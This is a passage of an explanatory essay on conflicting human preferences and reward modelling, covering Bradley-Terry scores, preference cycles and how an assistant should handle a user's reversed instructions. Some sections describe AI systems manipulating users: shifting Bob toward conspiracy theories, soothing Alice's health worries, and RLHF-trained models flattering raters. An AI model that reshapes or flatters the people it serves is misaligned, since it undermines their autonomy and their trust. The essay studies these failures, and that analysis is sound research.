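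Xing found that no set of single scores could fully explain 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. The misfit was small, and pooling votes from different people could also have caused it. Response times might help separate close comparisons from difficult ones. In an experiment where people judged the angles of bars, they averaged 2.2 seconds when the two bars were equally good answers and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But a rater who never notices a flaw might also answer quickly.

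### Asking, commitments and considered choices

*Recommended Selves* (2026) cites Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that choices are not enough to reveal what people prefer, and that observers also need "introspection and discussion". The simplest remedy is to ask. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. In the feed that is harder to stop, the user would report wanting 5 items after seeing 10. The same question would not identify the padded feed, because she sees as many items there as she wants, so the platform should also ask how worthwhile the session was. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a small sample may be enough to show whether users are more satisfied after longer sessions.

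Asking people what they want is reliable only if they know the answer and report it accurately. That is doubtful for some questions, such as what price to put on a bet.

Advance commitments, such as time limits, avoid some of this uncertainty because people have to face the consequences. But treating them as evidence of what people want assumes that people foresee temptation and that their earlier plan is the better guide. Beth would set a limit on donuts, but Alice would see no need for one, so an observer might wrongly conclude that Alice was content. In the phone experiment, people without limits underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so most of them may have been more like Beth.

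Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest inserting a break in the feed and watching how users respond. A user who is still interested will carry on, while one who leaves at once was probably not staying by choice. Platforms can also learn from return visits, because if the remaining users stay longer but fewer people come back, the feed may have become harder to stop using rather than better.

A third remedy is to give more weight to considered choices. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the most common signals platforms collect mainly reflect fast, emotional reactions. A platform could give more weight to follows and reposts, and less to replies and viewing time. This assumes that someone can tell in advance which actions people think about. Even a follow may partly reflect the algorithm, since people tend to follow accounts it has already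 shown them.

Considered choices can also harm other people. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's 20 or so tweets by what the user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But this was mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Evans and colleagues' method does not need a list of considered actions. The person's detour to the café was stronger evidence of what she wanted than either donut trip because it was hard to explain except as a way to avoid temptation. But this inference depends on the model of temptation. If she took the long route because she enjoys walking, her two visits to the donut shop were better evidence.

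## One score or several in training language models

Developers of language models mostly learn what people want by asking them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions, then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so its answers score higher. This method was behind the success of ChatGPT. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, but still rely on human feedback for style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

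### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

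A reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so it can give more weight to accuracy for a medical question and to imagination for a poem. But an answer's score cannot depend on anything outside that input, such as who the rater was or which other answer the rater saw.

Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Odds of two to one require a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would have to add up to 2.08, but for any score r, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero.

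The best-fitting scores are all equal. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate match its real one. Each answer here wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third against the other, an average of one half. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and more data would not change that.

### Scoring answers in pairs

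A score that depends on both answers can fit the cycle, like the function v(x, y) for circular preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, calculate such a score from vectors. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, a₁ and a₂ for A and b₁ and b₂ for B, and

s(A, B) = λ × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

This replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula. If every vector has length 1, the part in brackets is the sine of the angle from A to B. Suppose the three answers are 120 degrees apart and λ is 0.8. The sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87, so A scores 0.69 against B, as does B against C and C against A. Each score gives a predicted probability of two thirds, as it should.

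When every answer's second number is 1, the formula reduces to a difference of two scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Longer vectors contain several pairs of numbers, each with its own λ, which the model sets according to the prompt. With long enough vectors, the method can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs. It is also fast, because it needs only ten vectors to compare ten answers. An older approach, which feeds each pair of answers into a language model together, needs 45 comparisons.

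Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that no fourth vector in the same plane can beat all three answers in the cycle, because a vector beats only those less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Yet people might well prefer some fourth answer to all three. Longer vectors help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, some cycles still have no answer that beats every member. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score difference to the vector formula, so an answer with a high enough score can beat every member of any cycle.

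### How much the vectors help

The table compares how accurately the models predict preferences. For Zhang and colleagues' general preference model and for the hybrid, it shows the best version tested.

| Test | Size of model (parameters) | One score | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cycles | 2 billion | 50–63% | 100% | – |
| RewardBench | 2 billion | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
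| RewardBench | 8 billion | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 8 billion | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

A single score ranks the answers, so it gets at least one comparison in a three-answer cycle wrong and cannot average more than 67% on the first test. The researchers constructed these cycles from answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so the result shows what the models can represent and is not evidence that raters have circular preferences. On the other tests, the advantage of several scores almost disappears with the larger model. RewardBench 2 mostly involves picking the best of four answers, a task well suited to a single score.

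Better predictions do not always lead to better language models. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another AI model compares a language model's answers with reference answers. After three rounds of training with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the language model trained with the general preference model had a slightly higher win rate than the one trained with a single score (41.6% against 40.9%). But its answers were 22% longer, and after correction for length its win rate was lower (39.5% against 42.6%).

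Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a much better result, with a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against 41.9% for a single score. They scored each pair of numbers in the vectors separately and put the scores on the same scale before adding them. A language model then gains less from improving one quality, such as length, at the expense of the others. Their method also reduces a quality's weight during training if the differences between answers become concentrated in that quality. The improvement may therefore come from balancing several qualities rather than from representing cycles.

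A single score remains a strong default. It is simple, it lets developers pick the best of many answers immediately, and it averages out raters' random mistakes. Xing analyzed Chatbot Arena votes and found that single scores fit them fairly well, though not perfectly.

### When no answer is best

Whichever answer the language model gives in the cycle, there is another that a rater would usually prefer. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model of this kind in which training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a way of mixing answers that no rival mixture beats more than half the time. Such a mixture always exists. In the cycle, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. A rival that always gave A would win half of its comparisons with A, two thirds with B and one third with C, which is half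 overall.

The equilibrium can differ sharply from the option with the highest single score. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

| Answer | Average win rate | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1/6 |
| B | 35% | 1/6 |
| C | 50% | 2/3 |

A single score would rank A first because it easily beats B, and the language model would learn to give A every time, even though raters prefer C to A. The equilibrium mostly gives C. It is chosen to do well against the strongest rival, whereas the answer with the highest single score is the one that does best against an average rival. If B is a poor answer that the language model would never give anyway, A's wins over B are a bad reason to choose A.

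### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that even when there are no cycles, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often and there is enough data. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is not part of the reward model's input.

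In their example, a company asks students whether they want its college admissions assistant to tell them about a grant for low-income families. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by seeing the grant information instead of something else, while the other 20% gain 10 units. The information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But 80% of the students choose the alternative, so the reward model gives the grant information a lower score than the alternative.

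Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The range was wide when the two criteria conflicted, as they often do when someone tries to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Scoring such answers cautiously made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful ones.

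Their theory treats a rater's identity, the criterion she applies and her mistakes in the same way. This makes it very general but unable to distinguish conflict within one rater from disagreement between raters. As with May's marriage partners, pooling the votes of three raters with different but consistent rankings can produce the same cycle as in the first example, so the pooled votes cannot show whether any individual rater has circular preferences. The evidence that some people do comes from repeated choices between gambles.

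Cycles may be common when several people's preferences are pooled. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences unless they contain a cycle. With three or more raters whose rankings vary randomly, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But a cycle among bad answers does little harm if the majority prefers a better answer to each of them.

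Comparing answers in pairs can also hide how raters differ. Suppose half of the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of a third of the raters in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying such hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.

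The distinction affects what developers should do. Training a separate reward model for each rater would completely solve the problem for the three consistent raters, but it would not help with a rater whose own preferences were circular.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Individual raters are often inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated very similar material more than once. In the PRISM dataset, 19.9% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

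In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the measured inconsistency was 35.7%. This figure is an overstatement because it includes pairs in which one prompt actually was more harmful. Among pairs with the same meaning, about 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

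These errors do not fully average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half did, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

Direct comparisons of answers are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If their real preferences did not change and their mistakes were independent, they chose the wrong answer about 20% of the time. They were less consistent when they originally called one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on the clearer preferences. A single utility function with random error could produce this pattern, so the pattern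 is not evidence for several components.

The format of the question seems to matter too, as it does when people choose between bets and then price them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both separate scores and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. The two methods gave different results for about 59% of the pairs, usually because only one showed a tie. They favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of cases. Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so even these reversals may reflect disagreement between raters.

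Bansal and colleagues also found that the format of the human evaluation could change which training method looked better. They trained one reward model on an AI system's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the improvements were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the model trained on scores.

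### Separate scores and changing weights

Another approach is to score qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness separately. Shapira, Xiong and Singh point out in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that raters find it easier to compare answers on one quality at a time. Developers can then choose how to combine the scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 for both. Adding the scores favours the first answer, but judging each answer by its worse score favours the second.

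Either combination rule still gives each answer one number, so training on separate scores does not by itself create a multicomponent model. It does make the rule visible and easier to change. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago et al., 2026) goes further by letting raters call two answers incomparable, which applies the idea of several utility functions that must agree.

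Shapira and colleagues also describe a way to preserve disagreement without knowing who the raters were. They train a set of reward models so that if 70% of raters prefer one answer, about 70% of the models score that answer higher. A system can then offer several answers, or vary its answers in proportion to people's preferences.

Reward models can also adapt to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a model a few of someone's past choices and has it predict the next one. The paper proves that a simplified version can keep making errors no matter how many choices it sees, and that adding response times corrects this. The errors arise partly because the simplified model cannot undo the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. Response times may still help a better model when it has only a few choices to learn from.

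### Can one reward express every goal?

Researchers also disagree about whether a single number is enough in principle. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They thought such a reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021) that some aspects of intelligence require several separate rewards, and that relying on one makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

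*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on an agent's current situation and action. For example, suppose a robot may go out by the left or the right corridor but should return by the same one. Returning by the left corridor must then earn more than returning by the right if the robot went out by the left, and less if it went out by the right. A reward that doesn't depend on the outward route cannot meet both conditions. Including that route in the description of the robot's situation solves the problem, much as redescribing the options can make inconsistent choices fit one utility function.

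*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward of this kind to represent someone's preferences between ways of behaving. Four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity roughly means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. The fifth is that a one-step delay reduces the difference in value between any two futures by the same factor. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates these conditions.

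Human preferences can violate most of these conditions. People who cannot rank two careers violate completeness, circular choices violate transitivity, and common choices in Allais's gambles violate independence. Present bias violates the condition about time, because the first step of delay reduces an outcome's value more than later steps do. Decoys raise a more basic problem, since a person whose preferences change with the options on offer has no single set of preferences to test.

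A developer's own goals can also break the conditions. Suppose one version of a language model averages 9 for accuracy and 1 for harmlessness, and another averages 1 and 9. A developer who judges each version by its lower average gives both a 1, but would give a 5 to a system that picked one of the two at random for each conversation. Under independence, a mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than either, so no single reward can express this goal.

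## Which component an assistant should serve

An AI system that correctly represented all of a person's conflicting wants would still have to decide which to act on. Suppose a user tells her assistant on Sunday to block video sites on weekdays because she has a report due Wednesday. On Tuesday she wants to watch videos and orders the assistant to unblock the sites.

Personal agents now make such requests practical because they act through people's accounts. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases this way (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

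### The authority of the planner

One answer is that the assistant should keep the block, because Sunday's instruction reflects what the user wants in the long run. She seems to be a better judge on Sunday because she can compare the report with the videos while neither is immediately available. Kleinberg and colleagues rely on a similar view when they count only the reflective system's gains as welfare.

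But distance may also make people's judgment worse. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that someone might think about a pleasure too abstractly beforehand and fully appreciate it only in the moment. Neither view is obviously right, and Bernheim considers it arbitrary to favour one of a person's objectives over another.

The present-bias formula shows why her choices cannot settle which component the assistant should serve. Suppose β is 0.75 with no other discounting, the videos are worth 6 units on Tuesday, and the finished report is worth 7 on Wednesday. The formula then predicts both her request on Sunday and her reversal on Tuesday, but two of the readings Bernheim lists imply opposite mistakes.

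| Reading | True values on Sunday (videos, report) | True values on Tuesday (videos, report) | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | Overvaluing immediate rewards on Tuesday |
| Future bias | 3.4, 3.0 | 6, 5.25 | Overvaluing distant rewards on Sunday |

On the second reading, a reward does lose a quarter of its value for each day she has to wait, but she exaggerates rewards more than a day away. Brain scans may not help choose between the readings. Immediate and delayed payoffs activate different regions, but Bernheim notes that this fits either kind of bias.

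A defender of the planner could ask the user how she feels afterwards. If she usually regrets the Tuesdays she spends on videos and rarely the ones she spends working, that is some evidence for the first reading. But she makes that judgement on Wednesday, when the pleasure is over and the deadline has arrived.

She may also have learned something since Sunday, for example that her manager has sent her a training video. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aiming for what a person would want if she were better informed, which would justify unblocking the sites in this case. If she knows no more than she did on Sunday and simply wants something else, this standard would not help the assistant choose.

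### Choices she never contradicts

In 2009 Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for a person without deciding which of her objectives is the true one. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and whatever the conditions of choice, such as the time of day or the wording of the question.

The user chooses to block the sites on Sunday and to open them on Tuesday, so neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other. The criterion may still rule out some options. If she would always rather have half an hour of videos at lunch than have the sites open all week, the assistant should not open them all week when it could offer the half hour.

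The criterion is attractive because its rankings never form a cycle and it never overrules her choices. Anything she would choose from a menu counts as acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel proved that no other criterion that respects her choices in this way can rank more pairs of options.

But the criterion often gives no ranking. Suppose that β is 0.95 and each period is a day. On the first day, someone choosing between a pleasure now and a benefit later would wait if the benefit were about 5% larger. The criterion, however, depends on what she would choose under every possible arrangement, including one that offers her a slightly smaller reward immediately on each day of the wait. If she expects to give in tomorrow, she has less reason to hold out today, and each extra day multiplies the value of waiting by another 0.95.

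| Delay before the benefit | How many times larger than the pleasure the benefit must be to rank higher |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.11 |
| 7 days | 1.43 |
| 30 days | 4.7 |
| 1 year | About 135 million |

Bernheim accepts that, with periods this short, the criterion may help with brief procrastination but not with retirement saving. It becomes more useful if it ignores choices that result from factual errors. For example, if the user asked for the videos because she thought Tuesday was a public holiday, Sunday's instruction would stand. But giving in to temptation is not a factual error. The assistant still has to leave the sites either blocked or open on Tuesday, even if the criterion cannot rank the two options.

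### One function from conflicting parts

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explains his proposal for an AI system to combine a person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. The system would start from partial preferences, which are judgements people make within small mental models. For example, someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema is thinking about the film, herself and her friend, and ignoring almost everything else.

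The system would then combine these preferences using default rules. It would add together preferences about the world, which are rarely exact opposites. Preferences about a person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile, so the system would combine them to avoid losing too much of any one. The person could override these rules with meta-preferences (preferences about her preferences).

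Some invented scores show how this might work for the user.

| Option | Score for the report | Score for videos | Sum | Sum with the report counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the block | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Allow half an hour at lunch | 5 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Unblock all day | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

By default, the assistant would allow half an hour of videos. If the user wanted her plans to count twice as much as her passing moods, it would keep the videos blocked.

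Somebody has to choose the default rules and the scale for the scores, and different choices would give different results. Meta-preferences can also conflict, since on Tuesday she may want her moods to count for more. Armstrong replies that any full solution to aligning AI with human preferences would have to settle most of these questions, directly or indirectly. An assistant that allows half an hour of videos has somehow weighed them against the report, and explicit rules at least let her see how and object.

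Armstrong wants a utility function partly because it would be stable, and partly because he thinks agents without one lose value pointlessly. Thornley's and Petersen's work on incomplete preferences weakens the second reason. Armstrong also rejects simply refining a person's preferences until they are consistent, because very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent. The user could end her conflict by no longer caring about videos, for example, but she would lose something she values.

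Armstrong considers contradictions easier to deal with than situations a person has never considered. For example, a recorded lecture on a video site is both work and a video, and the user may not yet have a preference about whether the block should cover it.

### The norms of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms of its role rather than try to match its user's preferences. Many developers already do something similar, since the people who rate a language model's answers usually judge them against standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than by which answer they would personally enjoy.

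The right response to Tuesday's order would then depend on why the user has the software. An app she bought to help her concentrate might refuse. A general assistant might remind her of Sunday's instruction and the deadline, then do as she asks.

But the norms of a general assistant can conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant respects people's autonomy and does not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, which favours unblocking the sites. They also think a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which instead favours keeping the block if finishing the report matters more to her.

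They do not claim to have a definitive set of norms and think society should decide on them collectively. Even incomplete norms would be useful, because the user could know in advance what to expect. The norms would also forbid some responses, such as pretending that the video sites were down, regardless of which day's preference deserved more weight.

### Letting the user decide

The assistant could ask the user which instruction to follow, but her answer might depend on when it asked. On either Sunday or Tuesday, she would probably favour the instruction she gave that day. In Bernheim's framework, a choice about when to choose is part of a longer decision, so her answer has no special authority.

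A commitment that she can revoke after a short delay is more promising, because it protects her from temptation but still lets her act on new information. Suppose she agrees on Sunday that any order to unblock the sites will take effect an hour later, and that her present bias applies only to rewards available within the hour. If she asks at ten, the videos will be available at eleven, so she values them at 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. She values the report at 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, so she leaves the block in place. But if she learns that a video would help with her work and is therefore worth 9 units, she values it at 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 and asks to unblock the sites.

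A critic could object that the delay puts the planner back in charge by removing the immediacy that made the videos so attractive. The delay makes her worse off if the future-bias reading is correct, and it does nothing for people who do not foresee temptation and so never ask for one. But she chose the delay and can cancel it, and if it was a mistake, she loses only an hour of videos. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, most people offered time limits kept limits that they usually could not override immediately.

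This seems the best of the five answers for video sites, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It would work less well if she needed a site urgently, or if she wanted to stop herself gambling, because an hour might not be long enough to protect her savings.

### When the assistant changes the wants

The five answers so far take the user's wants as given, but an assistant she uses every day may change them. If it told her every Tuesday that everyone deserves a break, she might stop asking for the block on Sundays. Her choices would no longer contradict each other, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, applied only to her new choices, would rank open sites above the block.

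*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits.

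To analyse such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step to earn rewards. They add the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the world is in state s and the assistant takes action a, the probability of each possible next state is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ is the new state of the world and θ′ is the person's new cognitive state. The assistant can therefore change the person as well as the world. The reward also depends on θ, so the same action can please her in one cognitive state and upset her in another. The model leaves open which of these evaluations should count.

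In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the first theory and values it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations at each step, the total from showing him theories is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

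Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A recommender that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, even if users later lose trust in it.

### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
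| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence can pay if she approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system may stop her from changing her mind, or make her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have made without the system | The system gives up on helping her preferences improve further, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not affect how her preferences develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
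| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later rewards | The system is less capable and may still use tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The one that someone selects as correct | Someone has to select it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every possible one must favour the result at least as much as having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Recommenders that maximise engagement over time resemble real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This can encourage a language model to flatter them.

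Carroll and colleagues use the example of Derek to show a drawback of optimizing initial reward, although that option seems safer. Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, so the system encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original preferences.

Always serving the planner is one form of privileged reward, so privileged reward has the same difficulty of justifying the choice. ParetoUD is more like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion because it requires agreement. From the policies that pass its test, it selects one that no other passing policy can beat on some evaluations without doing worse on others. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

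ParetoUD also favours whatever would happen without the system. If the user had no assistant, the video sites would be open on Tuesday. Blocking them is worse according to her Tuesday preferences, so it fails the test, while leaving them open passes. The objective therefore favours her Tuesday preferences, though nothing in it shows that they are better for her.

The rewards alone may not show whether an influence is good. Someone who hates an exercise class at first and then loves it could have the same rewards as Bob, and most people would think better of a system that encouraged the class. Carroll and colleagues assume the system knows all the possible preferences and how they change, so better information about people would not remove the problem.

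They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, because people generally manage to help each other without a theory of which preferences should count. But they warn that companies often have commercial reasons to influence users in ways that harm them, which is less often true of a friend.
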